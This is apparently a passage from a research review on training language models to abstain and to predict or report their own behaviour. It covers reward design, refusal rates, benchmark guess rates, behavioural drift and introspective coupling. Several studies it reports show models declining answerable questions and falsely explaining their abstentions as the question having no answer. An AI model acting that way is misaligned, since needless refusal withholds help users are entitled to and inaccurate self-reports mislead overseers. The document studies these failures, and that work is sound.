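Reinforcement learning lets developers adjust the cut-off directly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones are clear but lack something essential, such as a request for the value of *x*² + *y* that never defines *y*. After some supervised fine-tuning on examples of good abstentions, the model earned these rewards, plus a fixed one for correct formatting:

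| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains what is missing |

Suppose the model would explain the gap correctly, and would have an even chance of solving the question if it were answerable. Abstaining then has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60 per cent. Without the penalty of −1, this cut-off would be 33 per cent, so the penalty moves the point at which abstaining becomes the better choice.

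Liang and colleagues trained versions with three penalties. The values of d′ below follow from their refusal rates:

| Penalty for declining an answerable question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 1.10 |
| 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.30 |

Adding the full penalty cut refusals of both kinds and left sensitivity almost unchanged, as a moved cut-off would.

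The training as a whole did more than move the line. The original model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones (18.8 against 9.4 per cent). This was partly unfamiliarity with the task, since five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, changed the rates to 23.2 per cent for answerable questions and 59.2 per cent for unanswerable ones (a d′ of 0.97). The trained model still separated the two kinds of question better, with a d′ of 1.30.

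The improvement, though, was mostly in spotting defective questions. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, it loses a point for saying "I don't know" and nothing for a wild guess. The reward thus discourages the model from admitting ignorance, and its "I don't know" comes to mean that the question has no answer, which describes the question more than the model itself.

### Declining questions the model could answer

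A cut-off that suits the training questions can be badly wrong for other questions. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used R-Tuning to train Llama3-8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 48.8 to 40.5 per cent on ParaRel, but from 68.4 to 26.3 per cent on TriviaQA and from 65.3 to 14.6 per cent on SciQ. Its answering score on TriviaQA was 47.7, compared with 77.3 in the GeoDe experiments, which used the same method to train the same model on TriviaQA.

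An and Xu propose a reinforcement-learning alternative. The model gives ten answers to a question, each marked "sure" or "unsure", and a separate program groups the answers by meaning. Training rewards "sure" when at least five answers agree and "unsure" otherwise, and adds a reward for correct answers. This kept TriviaQA accuracy at 61.7 per cent and raised the answering and abstaining scores to 82.6 and 62.0. On ParaRel itself, the answering score was 5 points higher than with R-Tuning but the abstaining score was 12.5 points lower, so the method exchanged one kind of error for the other. The reward for "sure" depends on consistency, so a model receives it even when it repeats the same wrong answer ten times. Trained accuracy estimates also miss these errors.

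*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for a moved cut-off. Its test has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For each question, a search program gives the model five passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. That copy contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions to the game, and one of them is how much protection copper horse armour gives. For that question, the search finds passages about leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and the model should recognise that none of them covers copper.

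They tested Trust-Align, a pair of models that other researchers had trained to answer from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain, against the Qwen2.5 models from which it was made. Dividing the accuracy over all answerable questions by the accuracy on attempted ones gives the attempt rates of the original models:

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy, all answerable questions | Accuracy, attempted questions |
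|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

After training, accuracy on the questions the models still answered rose by 2 points in the smaller model and fell by 3 in the larger one. It would have risen sharply if the models had been declining the questions they were likely to get wrong. The original 3B model scored 43.2 per cent on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, and about 57 per cent on those that Trust-Align 3B attempted. So Trust-Align 3B was only slightly more likely to decline harder questions, and it declined many that it could have answered.

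Thakur and colleagues caution that they tested these models outside their training setting. Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents do not contain the answer, while this test also accepts answers from memory. That difference probably explains only part of the result, because the search program found the passage behind the question in 91 per cent of the answerable cases, yet Trust-Align declined to answer more than half of them. This result is therefore good evidence about transfer to new material but weak evidence about its performance on the material it was trained for.

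Abstain-R1 did better in the same test, although its training had not included retrieved passages. It declined 87.7 per cent of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1 per cent of answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the existing trade-off between attempting and abstaining, because Gemini 2.5 Flash declined just as many unanswerable questions and attempted more answerable ones. But this trade-off line joins the best results of many models, so it does not show whether training improved one small model. A direct comparison with the original Qwen2.5-3B, given the same prompt, suggests that it did. The original declined 75.7 per cent of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9 per cent of answerable ones. Training therefore increased correct abstentions by 12 points and reduced attempts by about 3 points, which raised d′ from 1.40 to 1.78.

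### Abstention that comes from the prompt

The comparison also shows how much a prompt can do by itself. Switching to the Abstain-R1 prompt more than doubled the original model's rate of correct abstention, from 35.7 to 75.7 per cent, and lowered its attempts from about 98 to 76 per cent. In a separate trial, Thakur and colleagues told six ordinary models to answer only from a single retrieved passage. The models declined between 33 and 78 per cent of answerable questions, up from 5 to 19 per cent when they could also use their own knowledge. (The passage often lacked the answer, so many of these refusals simply followed the instruction.)

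Even the list of permitted answers can move the cut-off. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic puzzles whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice tests changed little.

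Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the puzzles on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66 per cent right. Guessing gives 50 per cent on a true-or-false question, so a model that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get that score. This is weaker evidence than Ling and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the models had been able to answer all along. When "Unknown" was available, the models were right on about 91 per cent of the puzzles they answered. The puzzles on which they abstained were therefore harder, and the option mostly made them decline more readily.

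The models' explanations for abstaining were much less accurate. When asked whether they had abstained because they could not solve the puzzle or because it had no answer, they chose the second reason in at least 94.6 per cent of cases, although all of these puzzles had a definite answer. Ling and colleagues suggest that models learn from training examples to write "unknown" in the same way for both reasons. In a family of open models, fine-tuning to follow instructions increased unnecessary abstention in the small versions but made little difference in the largest.

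Studies of abstention training should use the same prompt before and after training. Otherwise, a shift that a different prompt alone would have caused may look like an effect of the training.

### What a guess rate leaves out

Companies and testers often summarise abstention in one number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions, with open answers instead of options, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

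Rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In October 2026 this rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on the test, but its published scores imply a rate of about two thirds.

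These differences are large, but they do not show which model has the narrowest unreliable zone. Suppose the model from the earlier calculation, with a noise of 0.5, knows half of the answers. If all its attempts at known questions are right and all its attempts at unknown ones are wrong, its guess rate is 13 per cent. Halving the noise lowers the rate to 7 per cent and halves the width of the zone. Raising the cut-off by 0.5 instead lowers the rate further, to 2 per cent, but leaves the zone as wide as before, because the model has become no better at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

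Accuracy figures narrow down the possibilities but don't settle the question. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guess rate of 11 per cent imply that it got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 37 (the figures are rounded). Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and had a net score of 46, which implies 22 wrong and 10 without a full answer. Fable therefore gave full answers to about 27 more questions in every hundred than Gemini did, but got only about 9 more right.

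Carbon may be able to answer as many questions correctly as Fable but decline those where its chance of being right is around one in three. Or it may be able to answer fewer correctly but be better at identifying the ones it would get wrong. A tester could find out which by making Carbon answer the questions it declined.

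## Does training a model to predict its behaviour change that behaviour?

Researchers can check a self-prediction by running the model once, so they can easily collect tens of thousands of correct answers to train on. But this training can also change the model's behaviour, so the model may learn to accurately describe how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now.

### Predicting one answer at a time

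Binder and colleagues started this line of work by running each model on prompts from six datasets and recording properties of its answers, such as the second character or whether it picked the more wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 questions about these properties and tested it on six other datasets. The model had to reply without written reasoning so that it couldn't write out its answer and read off the second character.

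Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training raised accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent in GPT-4o and from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent in Llama 70B.

A model could improve in this way just by learning how language models tend to answer. To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. It predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, far less often than Llama predicted itself. Llama, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, reached 36.6 per cent, against GPT-4o's 49.4 per cent for itself. Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Extra data didn't help much either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. (GPT-3.5 had an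 advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.)

The trained models had also learned something about how likely they were to give each answer, although the training labels contained only each prompt's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70 per cent. On a test of this kind, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training a different model on Llama's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. Probabilities this accurate would help a user to recognise cases near a boundary, although they don't give the width of the unreliable zone.

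Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with its early layers working out what it would answer and later layers extracting the property. That would explain why the trained models could not reliably predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write, which may not be settled until the model has produced many more tokens. They also did no better at most other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

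In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. For questions about whether its choice would fit a certain ethical stance, the figures were 76 and 24 per cent. These questions have only two answers, so every prediction that missed the new behaviour matched the old one.

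Training Llama to predict its own behaviour changed that behaviour slightly. To keep the comparison between models fair, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on Llama's changed behaviour, which if anything gave GPT-4o an advantage. They didn't investigate how much a larger change could reduce the accuracy of the self-predictions.

### Four models and their drift

Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* includes behavioural drift as a central measurement. It first shows that models without training in self-prediction know little about their own tendencies. Across nine tests of behaviour, the average correlation between what models said they would do and what they did was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28). A forecast from the measured behaviour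 of other models did much better (0.53).

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. In each category, "yes" expresses a certain trait, such as a liking for risk, on some questions, and "no" expresses it on others. If a model expresses the trait on 70 per cent of the "yes" questions and 50 per cent of the "no" questions, its gap is 0.20. This gap measures how much the model leans towards "yes" whatever the content. They chose it because it differs greatly between models, so knowing how models behave in general does little to help predict it.

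Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The label was the model's own measured rate, for instance 83. After training, the researchers measured the behaviour again on 40 held-out categories. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps. Sampling noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.98.

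| | Drift in the gap | Before training | After training, against old behaviour | After training, against new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

All four models became much better at predicting their gaps. Gemma hardly drifted, and its reports fit its old and new behaviour about equally well. Qwen drifted more, and its reports fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

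As labelled, the Llama row shows the model's reports fitting its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. But Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama "partly describes the model it *used to be*", which implies the opposite. They add that they measured Llama's new behaviour on a smaller sample, which should have lowered the score, yet 0.934 is close to the maximum. Both remarks would make sense if the two Llama figures had been swapped. It is therefore unclear whether the old labels make Llama's reports look better or worse than they are, and Qwen is the safer example.

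Either way, the models that drifted more had a larger difference between their two scores after training: 0.006 for DeepSeek, 0.007 for Gemma, 0.098 for Qwen and 0.198 for Llama. With only four models, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24. Drift does not determine how accurate the reports are, though, since DeepSeek drifted least and had the lowest score against its new behaviour.

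### Why the target moves

None of the training examples required the models to answer the yes-or-no questions. The models' answers still changed because the answers and the reports depend on the same adapter.

Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to 60 of 100 questions of some kind and has learned to report 58. If training has meanwhile lowered its actual rate to 45, the report is 2 too low for the old behaviour and 13 too high for the new. In general:

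Error against new behaviour = error against old behaviour − change in behaviour

Better training on the old labels reduces the model's error in predicting its old behaviour, but does not correct for the change in behaviour. Even if the model learned its old rates perfectly and its actual rates then all fell by the same amount, its self-reports would be unreliable over a range as wide as that fall.

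The correlations in the table wouldn't reveal this error, since they don't change when every rate falls by the same amount. Even if the correlation between Llama's stated numbers and its new behaviour really is 0.934, those numbers could be far too high or too low. The average error in percentage points, measured against the new behaviour, would show how inaccurate they are.

### Becoming easier to predict

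Drift can also make self-reports look better than they are, by making a model behave more like other models. To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar subtract the improvement in a forecast based on other models' behaviour. On the test of discriminatory decisions, the correlations changed as follows:

| | Self-report | Forecast from other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
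| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |

Gemma provides the best evidence of a gain in self-knowledge. DeepSeek's reports barely improved, and most of its difference came from its behaviour becoming less typical. The Llama and Qwen results are shaky. Blandfort and Pawar leave these two models' discrimination scores out of their overview of all the tests because the measured behaviour was too noisy.

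They also trained each model to predict directly how many more or fewer times out of 100 it would say "yes" than a typical language model, with answers such as −17. This raised Gemma's difference to 0.403 but lowered DeepSeek's to −0.042. When they trained Llama the way Binder and colleagues had, its difference was close to zero, so all of its apparent gain came from more predictable behaviour.

Most of the gains were also narrow. Averaged over the tests that Blandfort and Pawar could score, training on rates raised the correlation of direct self-reports from 0.03 to 0.07 in Gemma, from 0.06 to 0.08 in Llama and from 0.02 to 0.06 in DeepSeek, and left Qwen at about zero. Gemma's average combines a large gain on discrimination with a large loss on sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Its correlation on sycophancy fell from −0.11 to −0.34. Errors may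 have moved from one kind of behaviour to another in Gemma, but the pattern was not consistent across models, as DeepSeek improved on sycophancy and got worse at predicting which subjects it would do well in. Changes in single training runs could also be noise.

### Single answers and general tendencies

A model may be able to predict whether it would refer a particular patient to a specialist without knowing how often it refers patients. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training on single prompts also teaches a model about such tendencies. They repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, again with 30,000 examples, on four models:

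| | Single-prompt predictions correct | Correlation, direct reports of tendencies | Correlation, reports after seeing the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

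Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose by 28 points, but its reports of its tendencies hardly changed. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right on 38 to 43 per cent of the single prompts, so the gains were substantial for every model.

In principle, a model could work out its tendencies from single-prompt predictions. Suppose it predicts its own yes-or-no answers with 74 per cent accuracy, whether the answer will be "yes" or "no". If it would say "yes" to 80 of 100 questions, it will correctly predict "yes" for about 59 of those 80 and wrongly predict it for about 5 of the other 20, or 64 in all. If it would say "yes" to only 20, it will predict about 36. The predicted totals are closer to 50 than the true ones, but they rise steadily with them, so their correlation with behaviour could be very high.

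The last column of the table comes close to testing this. The model saw each test question and predicted its response, and the researchers averaged these predictions. If the skill learned from predicting second characters and multiple-choice options had carried over to these questions, the correlations should have risen sharply. They rose slightly in two models and fell in the other two. The new skill therefore seems tied to the kinds of property the models trained on, in addition to any failure to add up what they know about single cases.

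Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they call a hypothesis. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what determines its next response, so training only has to connect this information to the report. But the model never computes a tendency across many situations while processing any one prompt. Training can then only teach such a tendency as a fact, such as "on questions like these, about 83", which is of no use for other kinds of question.

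This would also explain why training on rates improved reports only about closely related questions. Researchers could test it directly by using a linear probe to look for a model's rates in its activations. If the probe found them, the information would be present but missing from the model's reports, and better training might help. If not, a developer who wants accurate reports of tendencies would do better to give the model a record of its past behaviour. Even then, the model may have no advantage over other models in predicting its own behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave untrained models such records, another model with the same records predicted a model's behaviour better than that model did itself (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19).

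### Would more rounds of training help?

If training leaves a model's reports out of date, the model can be trained again on new labels taken from its changed behaviour, though this may change the behaviour again. The process has reached a fixed point when training on the model's current behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged, so the labels are still true after training.

Suppose that the model learns each set of labels perfectly. The mismatch between its reports and its behaviour is then the distance that its behaviour moved in the latest round. If the first round moves it by *d*, and every later round moves it by a fraction *q* of the previous move, then after *n* further rounds:

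Mismatch = *d* × *q*ⁿ

With Llama's drift of 0.269 as *d*, the mismatch would develop as follows:

| | After 1 further round | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| *q* = 0.9 | 0.242 | 0.196 | 0.094 |
| *q* = 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| *q* = 1.1 | 0.296 | 0.358 | 0.698 |

At values below 1, repeated training eventually works, though at 0.9 it takes 16 more rounds to get below Gemma's drift of 0.051. At 1 or above, the reports never come to match the model's behaviour.

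Even successful rounds can move the model far from the original. If all the moves go in the same direction, they add up to *d*/(1 − *q*), which is 0.538 when *q* is 0.5, twice the distance moved in the first round. The final reports would accurately describe the changed model rather than the original, which a developer might have wanted to know about.

The value of *q* also depends on where each round starts. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's gap by 0.27 regardless of the labels. An original gap of 0.50 falls to 0.23 in the first round, while the model learns to report 0.50. If the second round starts again from the original model but uses labels of 0.23, the gap again falls from 0.50 to 0.23 and the reports are correct, so *q* is 0 and one further round is enough. If the second round continues from the trained model, the gap falls to −0.04 while the reports say 0.23, and *q* is 1. Restarting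 from the original model therefore removes the part of the drift that doesn't depend on the labels.

Blandfort and Pawar define their procedure as a restart from the original model, but they ran only one round. One round gives *d*, but estimating *q* requires at least two. Fine-tuning also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so measuring how much of the movement is noise would require repeated runs with the same labels.

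*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines the same kind of loop outside language models. Its subject is predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a predictor stable if retraining it on the outcomes it causes leaves it unchanged.

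One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent, the true chance is 70. Retraining moves the forecast to 70, which raises the true chance to 75, and retraining again moves the forecast to 75, which raises the true chance to 76.25. The mismatch shrinks from 20 points to 5 and then to 1.25, so *q* is 0.25, and the forecast and the true chance both settle at about 76.7 per cent.

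This stable forecast doesn't have the lowest possible error. A forecast of 90 per cent makes the true chance 80 per cent, so it is 10 points too high, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more one-sided and thus easier to predict. A language model rewarded for correct self-predictions could likewise improve its score by becoming more predictable instead of more self-aware. Binder and colleagues checked for this by choosing test prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers were about equally varied, and their results held.

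For the general case, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges:

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

Here *ε* (epsilon) limits how far the outcomes can move when the predictor's parameters change by a given amount. Training tries to minimise the loss. *β* (beta) limits how quickly the loss's slope can change, and *γ* (gamma) is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards. After *t* rounds, the distance from the stable point is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)ᵗ times the starting distance, so *εβ*/*γ* corresponds to *q*. Retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly to the predictor and the loss has a sharp minimum. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 + *εθ*, where *θ* (theta) is the predictor's only parameter. Once *ε* exceeds *γ*/*β*, repeated corrections, however small, move *θ* further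 and further from the stable point.

The guarantee requires a loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, because many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge when one of the guarantee's conditions isn't met, though it may still converge. For language models, *q* therefore has to be measured, and it could differ between Gemma, which barely drifted, and Llama.

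### Self-descriptions that lag behind other training

Most training teaches a model tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, not how to report on itself. This training changes the model's abilities without anyone giving it new labels for its self-reports.

A quick test suggests that self-descriptions can become outdated as a result. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own capabilities and found that their estimates were too low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Letting the models search the web and run code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released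 after that date.

Variengien suggests that these self-descriptions come mainly from text about earlier models, even though the models have since practised very hard tasks millions of times. A flattering bias can't explain the result, since it would raise the estimates. But the low estimates may have causes other than lag. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the models knew which family they belonged to but not their version or size. Estimating a score on an index also requires knowing what its numbers mean, so a model might judge correctly that it can solve a certain problem and still place itself too low on the scale.

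A self-description lags behind a model only if it was once more accurate. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they could ask each copy which tasks it can do and then give it those tasks. The self-description would have lagged if early copies described themselves well and later ones gave the same answers while their abilities grew. If even the early copies were wrong, lag would not explain the errors, because the self-description was never accurate.

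## Can trained reports follow behaviour as it shifts?

If every change in a language model's behaviour makes its self-reports outdated, developers have to keep measuring the behaviour and retraining the reports. They would have much less work if the reports followed the behaviour without new labels. In *Strangers to Themselves*, nothing was done to keep the models' behaviour steady, and Qwen's reports described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Guo and colleagues found conditions in which reports match the new behaviour better than the old, an effect they call introspective coupling.

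### Old labels and a penalty for drift

Their models learn to report how an answer would change without a cue, such as a hint. The labels come from running the original model with and without the cue. The main experiments fine-tune all the weights of Qwen3-8B, separately for each of three tasks:

- In the hint task, the cue is a line such as "Hint: A" in one of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.
- In the story task, the model judges whether the person in a Reddit post behaved badly. The cue is an instruction that frames the story in the first or third person, since models tend to flatter a user who is telling their own story.
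- In the refusal task, the model receives harmful and harmless requests. The cue describes the user's role, for example as a sex-education teacher, and may affect whether the model refuses.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

Loss = average of −log *p*(label) + λ × average of KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first term trains the reports. The label is the report that was true of the original model, and *p*(label) is the probability that the model now assigns to that report. The term is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

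The second term penalises behavioural drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model gave A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. If the trained model gives them 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is 0.01, but at 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.23. The weight of the penalty, λ (lambda), is 1 in the main experiments.

Neither term rewards the model for describing its current behaviour. The penalty also doesn't stop the behaviour from drifting altogether, so the old and new behaviour sometimes call for different reports, as in this example:

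| | Answer with "Hint: A" | Answer without the hint | True report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | The answer would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | The answer would not change |

The label describes a model that follows the hint. A model that only memorised its labels, or learned how the original model behaves, would report that its answer would change to B. If the trained model instead reports that its answer would not change, it contradicts its label but describes itself correctly.

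### Reports that contradict their labels

When the old and current behaviour called for different reports, the trained models' reports matched the current behaviour in 79 per cent of cases in the hint task, 82 per cent in the story task and 63 per cent in the refusal task. Refusals are harder to predict because they depend on a whole written response, which another model has to classify. Without the training, the original model, given a few worked examples, produced the right report only 14 to 18 per cent of the time across the three tasks.

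Without the penalty, the reports instead fit the original behaviour better than the current behaviour. The model's answers also drifted much further. In the hint task, the share of questions on which the model gave the same answers as the original model, both with and without the hint, settled at about 86 per cent with the penalty but fell to about 54 per cent without it.

To test whether the drifted behaviour was simply easier to describe, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's answers and reports. The copy's reports matched the drifted model in 78.5 per cent of cases, exactly as often as the drifted model's reports had matched the original. The new behaviour was therefore no easier for another model to learn, and the drifted model described itself better than the copy described it. The copy's reports also fit its own behaviour better than the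 behaviour it had learned from. The effect appeared in four further models, from 4 billion to 32 billion weights.

### How closely must the labels fit?

Guo and colleagues suggest that coupling requires the labels to stay mostly true of the model throughout training. When they varied λ across five orders of magnitude in the hint task, the reports began to fit the current behaviour better once λ reached about 0.005, where drift also fell sharply.

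This doesn't show whether the model has to stay close to its original behaviour or only to its labels. To find out, they replaced the labels at every training step so that a chosen share were true of the current model and the rest were false. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent were true. At 60 per cent or less, the reports described neither the old nor the current behaviour well. The model's distance from its original behaviour hardly changed between these settings, so the difference must have come from how well the labels matched its current behaviour.

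The 70 per cent threshold may not apply elsewhere. The experiment used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times the usual one, because at the usual rate even many false labels did little damage. In another experiment, labels from a different model also taught Qwen to report on itself, but less accurately. The experiment replaced varying shares of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which matched Qwen's on only 53 per cent of questions, while the penalty still held Qwen's answers near their original values. After training, Qwen's reports fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of either original model, although their accuracy fell from 88 per cent with no Llama labels to 69 per cent with only Llama labels.

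Two further experiments count against the proposed explanation. As the learning rate rose from 0.000005 to 0.0001, the model drifted further from the behaviour its labels described, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between the two scores grew, because both fell but the fit to the old behaviour fell faster. At the lowest rate, there was no gap. Guo and colleagues suggest that large updates may push the model to reuse the computation that produces its answers when it reports on them, but they have not tested this.

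The other experiment trained adapters of different sizes instead of all the weights. An adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make to a layer. Coupling was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and kept increasing up to rank 256, even though the small adapters caused less drift than full fine-tuning. Keeping the labels true is therefore not enough to produce coupling. Developers often use small adapters, so they may get accurate reports that still don't follow later changes in behaviour.

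### Do answers and reports share a computation?

If the model uses the same internal computation to answer and to report, changing that computation should affect both. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers and different true reports. They copied activations between the two, one layer and word position at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the report:

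Effect = (score after copying − score before) / (score in the source run − score before)

The score is a logit difference, such as the logit for A minus the logit for B. Suppose it is −2 in the run that receives the activations and 3 in the run they come from. If copying the activations raises the score to 0, it closes 2 points of the 5-point gap, so the effect is 2/5, or 0.4. The effect is 0 if the score doesn't change and 1 if it reaches the source run's score.

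Across all layers and positions, the effects on answers and reports correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. So the same places in the network influenced both outputs, much more so after training with the penalty. The original model's low figure is less informative because that model could barely do the reporting task.

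These figures concern the answer *with* the hint. The evidence is weaker for the answer without it, which the report must also give. When the copying went from a question where the hint changed the answer to a question where it did not, the report and the hint-free answer shifted together. Copying in the opposite direction showed no such link. This test was noisier because the copied words differed between the two questions, but Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the asymmetry.

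### Reports on newly trained behaviour

So far, the behaviour had changed only as a side effect of training the reports. In a stronger test, the researchers deliberately taught the model new behaviour without training it to report that behaviour. They wrote multiple-choice questions about invented science, such as the classification of a "sorvian crystal", and trained the model on arbitrary answers. At the same time, they trained it to report on its answers to ordinary questions.

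The model's reports about the invented questions were right 90.5 per cent of the time, falling to 79.8 per cent on new invented questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor reports. In those cases it followed any hint it was given, so it could easily learn to predict that the hint would usually change its answer. But it also had to name the option it would choose without the hint, and guessing would rarely have succeeded because its choices were spread almost evenly over the four options. A model trained only on ordinary questions predicted the first model's answers no better than chance.

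In four other experiments, Guo and colleagues mixed the report training with more realistic material: real conversations with users, unusually warm replies, general web pages, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. The model's behaviour shifted each time, and its reports shifted with it. The reports matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also matched its current behaviour better than the reports of a model without the extra training did.

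In all of these tests, the report training and the other training ran at the same time. Developers may also train a model on something new after its report training ends. Binder and colleagues tested this only on a small scale, so it is an open question whether coupling would last through a long period of later training.

### Accurate reports without report training

Reports can also become accurate when a model trains only on the behaviour itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose between pairs of objects on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random hidden preferences about five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and slightly about its price. The model saw only the choices, never the weights behind them:

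Value of an object = Σ weight × attribute, with each attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Like Plunkett and colleagues, the researchers inferred the weights that best explained the model's choices. They compared these with the weights the model reported, on a scale from −100 to 100, in separate conversations. Decision performance is the correlation between inferred and intended weights, and faithfulness is the correlation between inferred and reported weights.

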